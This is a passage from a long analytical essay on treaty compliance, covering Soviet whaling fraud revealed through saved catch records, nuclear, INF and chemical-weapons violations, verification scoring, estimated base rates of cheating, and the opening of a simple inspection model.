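After that, no treaty restricted where Russia could put its radars. In December 2017 a new early-warning radar went into service at Yeniseysk, in the same part of Siberia, and helped close the remaining gaps in the country's coverage.

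## Soviet whaling: evidence from the true catch records

Soviet fleets began breaking the rules of the 1946 whaling convention in the 1948–49 season, but other governments had no proof until November 1993, six years after Soviet whaling ended. This lag of about 45 years is by far the longest of the four cases. The convention left the count to inspectors who worked for Moscow, and satellites, which found the Krasnoyarsk radar within three years, could not count whales killed in the open ocean.

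In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, the whale biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham estimate that Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them, about a third, out of the official statistics.

### Two sets of records

When a catcher boat killed a whale, its crew recorded the species, place and time on a form called a "whale passport". On the factory ship, scientists added the whale's sex and length and noted whether a female was lactating. A seaman also recorded the whale in a journal. Most of these records were accurate, because Soviet scientists and administrators wanted to know what the fleets had really caught.

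*Soviet Illegal Whaling*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, reports that the ship's inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling falsified the catch figures after they were recorded, every day or every week. They deleted undersized whales, nursing mothers and calves, and either deleted protected species or relabelled them as fin, sei or minke whales, which the fleets could usually hunt legally. At the end of the season they edited the figures again, leaving in a few infractions to make the data look realistic. The Ministry of Fisheries in Moscow then combined the returns from all the fleets, probably to keep the total within the quota. *Science* (2009), drawing on an earlier study by some of the same researchers, had reported that KGB officers made up the false figures.

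Inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet described some of the conversions in a secret report for 1967. An undersized fin whale might be recorded as a sei whale of legal length, a blue whale as a fin whale, and one right whale as two humpbacks.

Soviet fleets reported legal whales they had not caught to account for the oil and meat from whales they had killed illegally. In the Antarctic, they reported 52,931 fin whales, nearly 8,000 more than they killed. The historian Kurk Dorsey has suggested that they also over-reported to close the season early, so that Soviet ships could hunt without competition. Ivashchenko and Clapham made a quick check of the catch data and found too little over-reporting for that to work.

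Some fleets also put false figures in documents that no foreigner would see. In its secret production report for 1967, the *Dalniy Vostok* reported 4,785 whales, none of them blue, right or gray whales. Its scientists and inspectors counted 5,097, including 43 blue whales, 132 right whales and 124 gray whales. In *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell say they think the production reports were meant to hide catches of protected species, but they cannot say from whom.

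### Why the fleets cheated for so little

Soviet whaling was not driven by the large profits that poaching and illegal logging can bring, according to Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*. The state expanded whaling in 1946 partly because it badly needed fats and oil after the Second World War, but later the returns were poor. Crews often stripped the blubber and threw the rest overboard, and they sometimes measured a rotten carcass and dumped it whole. According to an article in Inverse, it is doubtful that the industry ever made a profit.

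Soviet crews had strong reasons to keep killing whales. State planners set each fleet monthly and yearly targets. Workers who met a target received a 25 per cent bonus, which rose to 60 per cent of their pay if they beat it by a fifth. Planners often based the next year's target on the fleet's latest output, so a good season made the next target harder to meet. The *Sovetskaya Rossiya* had a target of 128,500 tons in 1961–62 and produced about 141,900. Its next target was 138,150 tons, and it produced about 154,000.

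The ministry also judged whaling by the same system as fishing, which counted the gross weight of the catch. For fish, gross weight is close to the weight of the final product, but whalers discarded much of each whale. A whale too rotten to use therefore counted as much towards the target as a fresh one.

In the reports that Ivashchenko and colleagues examined, only one fleet, the *Dalniy Vostok* in 1967, beat a yearly target by enough to earn the 60 per cent bonus. It had missed its August target, so in September it went into the Okhotsk Sea, where it found a group of right whales off Sakhalin and killed 126. The fleet's inspectors wrote that the yearly target "would not have been fulfilled" if it had obeyed the regulations. They described their main task as helping to meet the plan while reducing violations, and they received the same bonuses as the whalers.

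Punishment for breaking the rules was light, whereas captains who missed their production targets could lose their posts. Inspectors on another fleet, the *Vladivostok*, recorded 869 illegal kills in 1968, and the ministry imposed 91 fines on 21 people, an average of about $176 each. The average basic salary in one fleet a few years earlier was about $8,600 a year. An inspector on the *Vladivostok* cabled Moscow that the captain was hunting protected bowhead whales. The captain continued for two more weeks before the ministry ordered him to stop.

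The ministry knew that the targets were harming whale populations. In 1967 scientists from both fleets reported that 72 per cent of one fleet's catch and 86 per cent of the other's was undersized, and that several species were in severe decline, but whaling continued. Ivashchenko and colleagues describe the deception as a planned system authorised at the highest levels of government, but most of the evidence they present concerns the ministry. The Krasnoyarsk radar began with a single decision to save money on a building site, whereas in whaling each month's target renewed the pressure to cheat, even when nobody at the top was thinking about the convention.

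### What outsiders could have noticed

The Soviet fleet behaved differently when foreigners were on board. Its first Antarctic factory ship, the *Slava*, carried Norwegians for its first two seasons, and Ivashchenko and colleagues say the illegal catches began only after those seasons. This is weak evidence, since the crew was also new to Antarctic whaling, but it fits what happened later when foreign observers arrived.

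The clearest sign of the fraud came from shore stations in Australia and New Zealand, which caught humpbacks migrating to and from the Antarctic. In 1960 the station at Tangalooma, in Queensland, caught its full quota of 660. In 1962 it caught 68 out of 600. New Zealand's catch fell from 361 to 32 over the same two years, and Norfolk Island caught 4 whales out of a quota of 170. Clapham, Mikhalev and colleagues, in *Catches of Humpback Whales, Megaptera novaeangliae, by the Soviet Union*, trace the collapse to the Soviet fleets, which killed 25,474 humpbacks in the two Antarctic seasons from 1959 to 1961. Shore whalers could see that the whales had gone, but they could plausibly have blamed non-Soviet whaling, which took about 33,800 humpbacks from the same populations between 1949 and 1962.

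Other evidence suggested more directly that the Soviet returns were false. In June 1967 a man flying to Nome, Alaska, photographed a Soviet catcher boat close to gray whales, with its harpoon line out. A US Air Force plane then found a Soviet factory ship nearby with carcasses on its deck. According to the positions Moscow reported, the nearest factory ship was almost 800 miles away.

The Soviet Union also reported catching mostly male sperm whales, although its fleets spent much of their time in the lower latitudes, where females and young whales live. Ivashchenko and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that nobody asked how the fleets had found so many males there.

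In 1965 the International Whaling Commission recorded "massive evidence" that whalers were killing sperm whales below the minimum length on a large scale. It did not name the countries responsible or describe the evidence, and it took no action. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that many people at the Commission knew the Soviet Union was whaling illegally, but probably did not know how much. Some members would have found a thorough investigation awkward, because the Soviet Union was not the only country submitting false data.

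### The observers who came in 1972

Norway proposed in 1955 that independent observers sail on factory ships. The Soviet Union opposed the idea for many years, and the Commission did not put the International Observer Scheme into effect until 1972. If the members had agreed within four years, observers would have been aboard during the two seasons when Soviet fleets killed more than half of all the humpbacks they took in the Southern Hemisphere.

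On paper, an agreement the Commission published in 1965 gave observers the right to watch operations freely, check the species, size and sex of each whale, and see all records immediately. Large-scale unrestricted catches stopped after 1972.

The North Pacific sperm whale figures show how much the observers may have improved Soviet reporting. In 1966 Soviet fleets killed 15,205 sperm whales there and reported 9,477. From 1973 the true and reported totals agree almost exactly, but they had already come within 116 whales of each other in 1971, before the observers arrived. The fleets were still misreporting the sex of the whales. Over 1970 and 1971 they killed 9,011 females and 5,725 males, but reported 1,789 females and 12,290 males. This continued until the observers came on board in 1972. But the Commission also lowered the minimum length for sperm whales in June 1972, which made many more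 females legal and gave the fleets less reason to misreport them.

Crews soon found ways around the observers. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet whalers killed at least 17 blue whales in the observer scheme's first year. When a catcher boat had an illegal whale, its crew radioed ahead to the factory ship. People there had to distract the observer for only about half an hour while the crew cut up the carcass. Officers sometimes invited him to a cabin for food and plenty of vodka.

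On at least one fleet, the *Sovetskaya Ukraina*, the crew continued to falsify the numbers. They might kill three minke whales and record two larger ones, calling the missing animals "green whales". They also recorded "air whales", which nobody had caught, to meet the targets for particular areas. The observers on Soviet fleets all came from the Japanese whaling industry, and Japan was buying whale meat from Soviet ships, so some observers had good reason not to look too closely.

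Whalers and scientists have since disagreed about whether future whaling would need stricter checks. Sidney Holt, a biologist who worked with the Commission for decades, told Science that the Soviet data showed the need for a "watertight" international system. Lars Walløe, a Norwegian whale scientist, replied that whalers now hunt for meat instead of oil and have less incentive to deceive. Walløe may be right about today's whalers, but the Soviet fleets pursued production targets more than oil revenue, so switching to meat would not have removed their motive to deceive.

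### How the truth came out

Soviet biologists preserved evidence of the fraud, which the convention's own procedures had not exposed. Biologists on the ships had to sign a KGB statement promising never to release their data, and the rules required the research institutes to destroy the whale passports within months. Dmitri Tormosov, who had been both a biologist and an inspector, thought this an unacceptable waste. He secretly saved more than 57,000 passports, a complete record of fifteen years' whaling by the fleet *Yuriy Dolgorukiy*. Science reports that he smuggled them out of a ministry laboratory one page at a time and hid them in his potato cellar. Another biologist, Yuri Mikhalev, gave copies of the true records to colleagues elsewhere, and lost his research job because he complained so loudly about the false ones.

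In November 1993 Alexei Yablokov, President Yeltsin's adviser on ecology and health, disclosed the illegal whaling at a conference of marine mammal scientists. The foreword to *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by the Soviet biologist Berzin, likens the speech to "a national confession". As with the biological weapons programme, the admission came from a new government with little reason to protect the old one. Biologists then began handing over their data.

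Researchers rebuilt most of the Antarctic catch record first. The North Pacific record took until 2013 because they had to find secret industry reports in Russian archives. Where a fleet's reports disagreed, they used the figures from its scientists or inspectors, on the advice of people who had been aboard.

Some Japanese scientists doubted the revised Antarctic figures, arguing that the ships could not have processed so many whales in the time available. Ivashchenko and colleagues answer that Soviet crews often took only the blubber, which allowed the largest factory ship to process 100 humpbacks a day. The collapse at the Australian and New Zealand stations supports their account, since the whalers there kept their own counts.

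### What the rebuilt records add up to

The table combines the Antarctic totals for 1946–86 with those for the North Pacific for 1948–79, both from Ivashchenko and colleagues.

| Species | Antarctic, killed | Antarctic, reported | North Pacific, killed | North Pacific, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm | 116,147 | 74,834 | 153,686 | 132,505 |
| Sei | 59,327 | 33,001 | 7,698 | 11,363 |
| Minke | 49,905 | 17,079 | 689 | 686 |
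| Humpback | 48,721 | 2,710 | 7,334 | 4,680 |
| Fin | 44,960 | 52,931 | 14,167 | 15,445 |
| Blue | 13,035 | 3,651 | 1,621 | 858 |
| Right | 3,368 | 4 | 681 | 11 |
| Other | 2,873 | 1,558 | 4,307 | 4,067 |
| All | 338,336 | 185,768 | 190,183 | 169,615 |

For the North Pacific, the paper's abstract gives 169,638 reported whales and a difference of 20,568, but subtracting 169,638 from 190,183 leaves 20,545. The paper's table gives 169,615 reported whales, which produces the stated difference. The 23 extra whales in the abstract seem to be gray whales, since it lists 24 as reported and the table lists only one.

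A much larger uncertainty comes from fleets and years with no true records. For these Ivashchenko and colleagues added 5,600 sperm whales, based on the average gap in years they could check. That brings the North Pacific to 195,783 killed and 26,168 unreported. Adding the Antarctic gives the worldwide estimate of 534,119 killed and 178,726 unreported. (The second figure uses an Antarctic reported total ten higher than the one in the table.)

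These differences understate the deception because the fleets also reported fin and sei whales they had not caught, which offsets some of the whales they hid. The Antarctic fleets hid about 160,700 whales if we count only the species that Moscow under-reported, compared with a net difference of about 152,600. Even when sperm whales were reported, the records often gave the wrong sex or length.

### The Japanese lengths

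The true Soviet records also let researchers check Japan's catch reports. Until 1972 whalers could not legally take a sperm whale shorter than 11.6 metres, and few females grow that long. Soviet and Japanese fleets hunted the same species in the same oceans, so the females they caught should have been similar in length. Ivashchenko and Clapham therefore compared the lengths in the secret Soviet records with those Japan had reported to the Commission.

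*What's the Catch?* (Clapham, 2015) summarises research on the North Pacific, where Soviet fleets killed 12,578 females in 1968 and 1969, of which 824 (6.6 per cent) were of legal length. Japan reported killing 1,568 females and said that 1,525 (97.3 per cent) were legal. Adjusted for hunting effort, Japan's claimed catch of legal females was up to nine times the Soviet catch. For part of August 1969, when both countries were hunting in the same area, Japan claimed more than 30 times as many legal females as one Soviet fleet caught.

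*Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) repeats the comparison for the Southern Hemisphere, using Tormosov's records. From 1960 to 1971 his fleet killed 5,536 females, 153 of them legal. Japan reported 5,799 females, 5,686 of them legal. Nearly nine in ten of the Japanese females were reported as 11.6 to 12.0 metres long, just over the limit. Both countries caught almost all their females north of 50° South, so hunting in different latitudes cannot explain the gap.

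A high percentage of legal whales would prove little by itself, because law-abiding crews would pick out the largest females. The number of legal whales is harder to explain that way. Soviet crews took females of any size, so they should have caught many long ones if there were many to catch. If the secret Soviet records exaggerated any lengths, the real gap was larger than it appears.

After 1972, the share of females caught by Japan that were longer than 11.5 metres fell from 98 to 9 per cent. Clapham and Ivashchenko attribute this to the observers, but the minimum length also dropped to 9.2 metres in 1972. This weakens the evidence, because even honest crews would have started taking smaller whales.

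The comparison indicates that Japanese fleets falsified lengths, but it doesn't show how many whales they failed to report or who gave the orders. Other evidence makes deliberate falsification more likely. A Japanese scientist said that biologists on the factory ships were not allowed to measure the catch. *Examination of the reliability of catch statistics*, a study of Japan's coastal sperm whaling, judged the reported catch totals, lengths and sex ratios unreliable to an unknown extent. Ivashchenko and colleagues know of no evidence that Japan cheated on the Soviet scale or that its government planned the falsification.

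### What the fraud did to the whales and the science

The Soviet catches did great harm, but they were only part of the damage, because whalers had already depleted many populations legally under quotas that the Commission set too high. Estimates from 2008 put humpbacks off eastern Australia at 27–31 per cent of their original number and those of the South Pacific islands at 20–25 per cent. In the eastern North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed 529 right whales from a population that was already small, and researchers later estimated that only about 30 were left.

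False returns also led the Commission to make a bad rule in 1972. Moscow had reported catching mostly male sperm whales, so the Commission believed that males were under heavy pressure and lowered the minimum length to shift some of the hunting to females. But the Soviet fleets had been killing large numbers of females for years, and Japan had falsified its sex ratios too. The new limit therefore encouraged whalers, including those who obeyed the rules, to hunt the animals that most needed protection.

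Errors in the reported catches misled scientists long after the whaling stopped. In 1991 the geneticist Scott Baker went to New Zealand's Cook Strait to study humpbacks and found none, although the species was recovering off Australia. He wondered whether something in their environment had changed. The corrected records also moved the peak of world whaling from 1937 to 1964, when whalers killed 91,783 animals. Soviet crews killed about 40 per cent of them.

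Scientists use the number of whales killed to help estimate how large a population once was and how far it has recovered. They can now use the true Soviet figures, but have no secret records with which to correct Japan's. Clapham and Ivashchenko advise against using the Japanese sperm whale data in population assessments. Whalers killed almost 315,000 sperm whales in the North Pacific during the twentieth century, and the state of that population was still unclear in 2015.

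## How common cheating is: counts across treaties

The four violations had different causes, and the time other governments took to prove them ranged from under three years to about 45.

| | Soviet biological weapons | Iraq's nuclear programme | Krasnoyarsk radar | Soviet whaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Money for genetics, military interest, perhaps suspicion of the United States | A counter to Israel's nuclear weapons | Avoiding the cost of building in the Arctic | Production targets and bonuses |
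| Cover | Civilian drug and biotechnology institutes | Plants and uranium left out of its reports to inspectors | A claim that the radar would track objects in space | False catch returns |
| Checks in force | None | IAEA inspections of declared sites | American satellites | Inspectors working for Moscow; foreign observers from 1972 |
| Discovery lag | About 14½ years | About 9½ years | Under 3 years | About 45 years |
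| Who exposed it | A defector, then President Yeltsin | Post-war inspectors, using foreign intelligence and defectors | American satellite analysts | Soviet biologists and an adviser to Yeltsin |
| Penalty | Private protests and demands for access | Prolonged sanctions and forced disarmament | American refusal to conclude a new strategic arms treaty | None |

### What the four cases share

The two treaties without an independent check had the longest lags, and the one that relied on satellites had the shortest. But four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the radar was also by far the easiest thing to see.

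The lags also depend on what counts as proof. In 1984, five years before Pasechnik defected, the American government publicly accused Moscow of running an offensive biological weapons programme. Ford (2020) quotes the charge in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a review he wrote as a senior State Department official. The same passage included the unsubstantiated charge about toxins, and an outsider reading it in 1984 could not have known which charge to believe.

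Insiders supplied evidence in all four cases. Pasechnik and Alibek described Biopreparat, Hussein Kamel's defection revealed Iraq's crash plan, and Tormosov saved the whale passports. Satellites found the radar without insiders' help, but it took Soviet officials' papers and memoirs to explain why the planners had put it there. None of the four treaties gave insiders a protected way to report what they knew.

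Most of the confessions came after a change of leader or a lost war. Yeltsin's government admitted both the germ weapons and the whaling, and Iraq opened its sites only after defeat. Baker finds the same pattern in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya, where new leaders or new incentives led, to varying degrees, to the disclosure of secret nuclear work. The discovery lag therefore depends partly on how long a government lasts. If the Soviet Union had survived another twenty years, the whaling fraud might have stayed secret for most of them.

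Only Iraq suffered heavy penalties, and the Security Council had first imposed those sanctions over Kuwait. The Soviet Union lost a half-built radar and some credibility. The motives were less warlike than the word "cheating" suggests, since the radar planners wanted to save money and the whalers wanted their bonuses. Three of the four cases come from one government, so they are closer to two independent examples than to four.

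### Baker's count of nuclear violations

We have to count violators across a whole class of agreements to find the base rate of cheating, which is how often parties cheat before we consider the details of any one case. The best counts are for nuclear agreements because governments have watched them closely.

In a 2023 review, Baker takes his count of violators from a Harvard Belfer Center paper that identifies seven states that sought nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None obtained a weapon while still a member. North Korea came closest, and it announced its withdrawal several years before it had a bomb.

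Under its older safeguards, the IAEA missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which had the standard agreement. It also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. The safeguards worked better for monitoring declared material, as negotiators had designed them to do. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a safeguarded facility, although Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to. The first inspections in North Korea showed that it had processed more plutonium than it claimed.

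Baker also finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used system of checks for each type of nuclear agreement. For the NPT, this is the standard agreement combined with the Additional Protocol. For the limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, it is the inspections and data exchange under the INF Treaty and two strategic arms treaties, START I and New START. For test bans, it is an international network of sensors, which has picked up all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

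This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A failure becomes known only when something else exposes a violation that the system missed, so violations nobody has found don't appear in the record. Few states have tested these systems, and Iran is the only one known to have pursued a weapons programme while the protocol was in operation. A system that catches only half of all attempts would still catch two out of two a quarter of the time.

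The IAEA's conclusions are also more cautious than "no known failure" suggests. For 2021, it reported that it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force. The pandemic doesn't explain this, since the figure was 62 of 131 the year before it began.

The IAEA has relied heavily on other governments to tell it where to look. Baker counts four states in which it investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the war. He cites analysts who argue that American intelligence told the IAEA about Iran's first secret plants before the exile group announced them. Iran told the IAEA about a later enrichment plant, Fordow, shortly before Western governments revealed it, reportedly because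 Iran had learned that they knew. A state that intelligence agencies watch less closely, or would rather not embarrass, might find it easier to hide such facilities.

### What has changed since 2023

The list of seven still stands, but the systems with the best records have weakened. Inspectors in Iran lost much of their access after the bombing of June 2025. American and Israeli forces attacked the country again on 28 February 2026, according to Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. In Syria, by contrast, the IAEA reached undeclared nuclear sites for the first time, according to an August headline carried with UNN's *Syria has begun destroying the remnants of Assad-era chemical arsenal* (2026).

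Burma could be an eighth name to add to Baker's list. The US State Department's April 2025 compliance report has entries under the NPT for Burma, North Korea, Iran and Syria. An entry records American concerns, though, and does not establish that a state sought a bomb.

The United States and Russia no longer have any treaty with inspections between them. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, and Tefera and colleagues note that New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* reports that Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and that American officials found it in violation for refusing inspections and data updates. Moscow said it was still keeping to the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* reports that Russia also revoked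 its ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in November 2023. The suspension and the revocation both weakened arms control, but neither was covert defection, because Russia announced them.

### The American charge over a Russian missile

Baker finds one allegation of serious secret cheating under the three inspected treaties between Washington and Moscow. The 1987 INF Treaty banned the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed more than 2,600 of them. American officials say Russia then secretly developed a new one, the 9M729 (SSC-8).

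According to Ford, Russia probably began work on the missile by the mid-2000s and started flight tests in 2008. American diplomats first complained about it privately in May 2013, and the State Department made the charge public in 2014. Russia denied it, finished the missile and deployed several battalions. The first complaint therefore came about five years after the first flight test and perhaps eight years after development began. Baker gives five years from the start of development, which fits the date of the flight tests better than Ford's date for the start of development. In its annual compliance reports from 2010 to 2013, the State Department said that no new issues had arisen under the treaty.

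The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so American intelligence had to find the missile without them. Baker tentatively judges that it did so well enough. Five years after the first American allegations, Russia reportedly still had fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet stock of such weapons before the treaty. The missile may also have been impossible to identify as a violation until late in its testing. This standard is reasonable if the worry is a sudden military advantage, but it is less reassuring about compliance, because Russia kept building the missile for years after the United States had detected the violation.

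The penalty was also strange, because it freed Russia from a treaty that, by Ford's account, it had wanted to end or change since at least 2004. The United States declared a material breach in 2018, then suspended its obligations and withdrew in 2019. Russia did not have to withdraw itself, but it also lost the limit on American missiles.

The Soviet government eventually admitted the Krasnoyarsk violation, but Russia has made no such admission here. The published case consists largely of American statements, so the public has to take much of it on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the department's 2020 report for offering little evidence for its findings.

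Ford argues that Moscow's cheating follows its relations with the United States, rising in hostile periods and falling in friendly ones. His own account only partly fits this. He records that Russia consistently complied with its treaties with the United States on long-range nuclear weapons, including New START, while it was allegedly building the missile banned by the INF Treaty. A likely reason is that New START limited weapons to numbers Russia could accept, while the INF Treaty banned a weapon it wanted.

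### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria deceived inspectors under a treaty with much stronger checks than the biological convention. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack at Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* says that by 2016 outsiders thought inspectors had seen the end of the programme. But the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014.

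The inspectors questioned Syria's declaration. From 2014 on they raised 26 issues with it, and they had settled seven by the autumn of 2026, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026). In 2021 the treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights, but Bashar al-Assad's government still did not give a full account. The inspectors could tell that the declaration was incomplete, but not where the rest was.

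Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of bombs and rockets that Syria had never declared. Syria's new representative to the OPCW put the number at more than 70 and said the find also included sarin ingredients. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that the new government has added a production facility, two storage sites and hidden munitions to Syria's earlier declaration. In August the government destroyed 42 aerial bombs under inspection. Because they were unfilled, they show that the old government hid delivery equipment, but not how much agent it kept.

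The munitions were discovered more than twelve and a half years after Syria's accession, a lag close to Biopreparat's despite the OPCW's far greater powers. The inspectors recognised that something was wrong much sooner, after about a year, but proof came only when the government changed.

Hernández and Quinn (2022) reported in *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* that an American assessment covering 2021 listed Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria as violators of the chemical convention. These four are about 2 per cent of the treaty's 193 parties as of December 2025. Iran and Syria are also among Baker's seven, and American officials have accused Russia of violating the biological, chemical and INF treaties. Violations seem to cluster in a few governments, so the average member is a poor guide to how those governments behave.

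### Scoring the checks

Researchers have recently tried to measure how strong each treaty's checks are. The Alva Myrdal Centre, a research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms control agreements. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, used it to score 31 of them from 0 to 100. They combined six features:

- the number of checking mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
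- whether an independent body or the parties themselves carry out the checks
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
- what the treaty provides on national technical means
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2. Automatic inspections and coverage each have a weight of 1.5, and the other two features have lower weights. Readers can change the weights on the project's website and see how the rankings change.

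High scores do not always go with good compliance. The table compares some of the scores with what is known about compliance. The compliance record for the last two treaties comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), which rated dozens of historical attempts at arms control.

| Agreement | Score | Record |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | No known serious secret violation |
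| New START | 56.84 | Russia openly suspended its participation |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | American charge of a secret missile |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | The United States left, then Iran expanded its programme |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | A vast secret Soviet programme |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | Successful |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | Successful |

The Antarctic and seabed treaties have weaker checks than the biological convention but better compliance records, presumably because few governments have wanted to put weapons in either place. The INF Treaty scored nearly three times as high as the biological convention, yet Russia allegedly broke it. So the scores measure the opportunity to cheat but not the desire to.

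The scores have other limits. A single score covers the INF Treaty's whole life, including the years after its inspections lapsed. The low weight on national technical means is debatable, since satellites exposed the Krasnoyarsk radar faster than any other method exposed the other three violations. The method is not precise enough to justify two decimal places. Miars and colleagues built the score at a two-day research event in April 2026. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists the paper introducing the database as still under review.

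Miars and colleagues also found that treaties on more dangerous weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average than the rest. They attribute the highest scores mainly to political balance, because Washington and Moscow each had the incentive and the power to demand thorough checks of the other. If they are right, governments accept the strongest inspections when both already want the treaty to work, so the inspections can't be the only reason for those treaties' good record.

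Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their oversight and found that nearly 40 per cent had none. Compliance with those agreements, about fifty in all, can't be scored because there was no official way to bring a violation to light.

### Working out the base rate

Of the NPT's about 185 non-nuclear members, seven (3.8 per cent) sought nuclear weapons. Only one of the seven, North Korea, built a bomb, and it did so after announcing its withdrawal. As far as anyone knows, no non-nuclear member has built a bomb while still in the treaty.

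But most of the 185 could not have built a bomb, or had no enemy that gave them reason to want one. Their compliance is weak evidence of how a state with a nuclear industry and a dangerous neighbour would behave. There is no definitive list of members that had both, so the two smaller groups in the next table are illustrations. The size of the smallest group roughly matches forecasts from around 1970, which Scharre and Lamberth cite, that 25 to 30 countries would have nuclear weapons within a few decades.

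The count also includes only violations that came to light. If investigators find a share *p* of all violators, the true number is the number found divided by *p*. If they found seven and *p* is one half, there were fourteen.

| Members counted | Share that cheated if all were found (7) | Share that cheated if half were found (14) |
|---|---|---|
| All 185 non-nuclear members | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| 50 with a substantial nuclear industry | 14% | 28% |
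| 25 with the industry and a strong motive | 28% | 56% |

The same seven violators can therefore give a cheating rate of 4 per cent or of more than half, depending on the comparison group and on how much cheating went undetected. The bottom row assumes that every violator, detected or not, belongs to the group of 25. Some of the seven may not have had much industry of their own, and under a strict definition of the group they would be excluded from both the numerator and the denominator.

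The rate of cheating is higher among great powers, but the sample is much smaller. Baker's review covers six American agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia that limited nuclear arms or missile defences. Moscow certainly committed one serious violation, at Krasnoyarsk, and the INF missile is a second if the American charge is true, which would mean Moscow seriously violated one in three of the agreements. President Reagan also accused the Soviets of using former missile sites in breach of the 1972 interim agreement on offensive weapons, and counting that lesser charge would raise the rate to half. Baker regards keeping strategic weapons far above the permitted numbers as the most serious breach possible, and neither side is generally thought to have done this under any of the six agreements.

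Slow discovery also makes the count for recent years too low, even if every violation is eventually found. Seven programmes in the 56 years since the NPT took effect in 1970 is one every eight years. If each stays hidden for about ten years, as Iraq's did, an average of 10 ÷ 8, or slightly more than one, is running undetected at any moment.

### Why the counts mislead

The share of violations that go undetected probably varies by treaty. Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes have stayed secret. States want nuclear weapons for deterrence and prestige, which they gain by letting others know about the weapons, and changes of leadership expose secrets. Israel and South Africa were slow to announce their weapons, but the other eight states that obtained them were not. The first reason does not apply to germ weapons, which Soviet planners valued partly for their secrecy,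 or to whaling, where the fleets gained nothing from publicity. A *p* of one half may be too pessimistic for nuclear weapons and too optimistic for biological ones.

Governments also decline to sign treaties they expect others to break. Scharre and Lamberth describe arms control as the exception among rival states, partly because the openness that would reassure a rival could also expose military weaknesses. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water left out underground tests, after the nuclear powers failed to agree on how to inspect for them. The record of violations therefore omits any cheating that would have happened under an underground ban in the 1960s. The low rate of cheating under existing treaties might not hold for a treaty that governments have so far thought too risky to sign.

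The same selection effect occurs within a treaty when extra checks are voluntary. For example, the Additional Protocol's good record leaves out states such as Syria, which never joined it.

Some treaties have good compliance records because they require little. When the United States and Russia agreed in 2002 to cut their deployed strategic warheads, American intelligence agencies doubted that they could verify Russian compliance once START I had lapsed, but they expected Russia to comply because it could not afford a larger arsenal. Scharre and Lamberth mark only one of the twenty Cold War entries in their table as plainly unsuccessful, a 1980 protocol on landmines. They define success as restraint in what states build or use, so they rate the biological convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", even though one exception was Biopreparat. That is a fair way to judge whether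 treaties do good, but it hides how often parties break them.

Counts based on accusations can err in either direction, because governments make accusations for political reasons as well as from evidence. The State Department made firm charges over Russian biological weapons in 2005 and 2025, but in 2010 it reported that it had seen no sign that Russia's work broke the Biological Weapons Convention, though it remained unsure that Russia had met its obligations. Old suspicions sometimes turn out to be right. In its 1993 compliance report, the American government mentioned published claims about a new Russian nerve agent, which it could not assess, and in 2018 Russian operatives used such an agent in an attempted murder in Britain. The 2025 report has an entry for China under the biological convention but none under the NPT. That gives some reason to suspect China, but nowhere near enough to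 claim that it always breaks its word.

The last distortion comes from how people choose examples. A list of four broken treaties would look the same whether states broke four treaties in five or four in five hundred. The Krasnoyarsk radar is famous because Washington complained about it for six years, while governments that sent the IAEA accurate reports every month get little attention. Supporters of treaties can make the opposite mistake by listing the bans on weapons on the Moon, on the seabed and in Antarctica, which few states were tempted to break.

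## When cheating pays: models of compliance and inspection

Simple models of the decision to cheat can show how a government's choice would change if inspectors had better access or other states threatened heavier penalties. A count of past violations gives a rate but cannot show this. The most basic model uses only three numbers.

### The inspection model

Let *G* be what a state gains from a violation that nobody discovers, *P* what it loses if others discover it, and *p* the chance that they will. Count keeping the treaty as zero, and assume that discovery wipes out the whole gain. On average, cheating is then worth

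(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *P*

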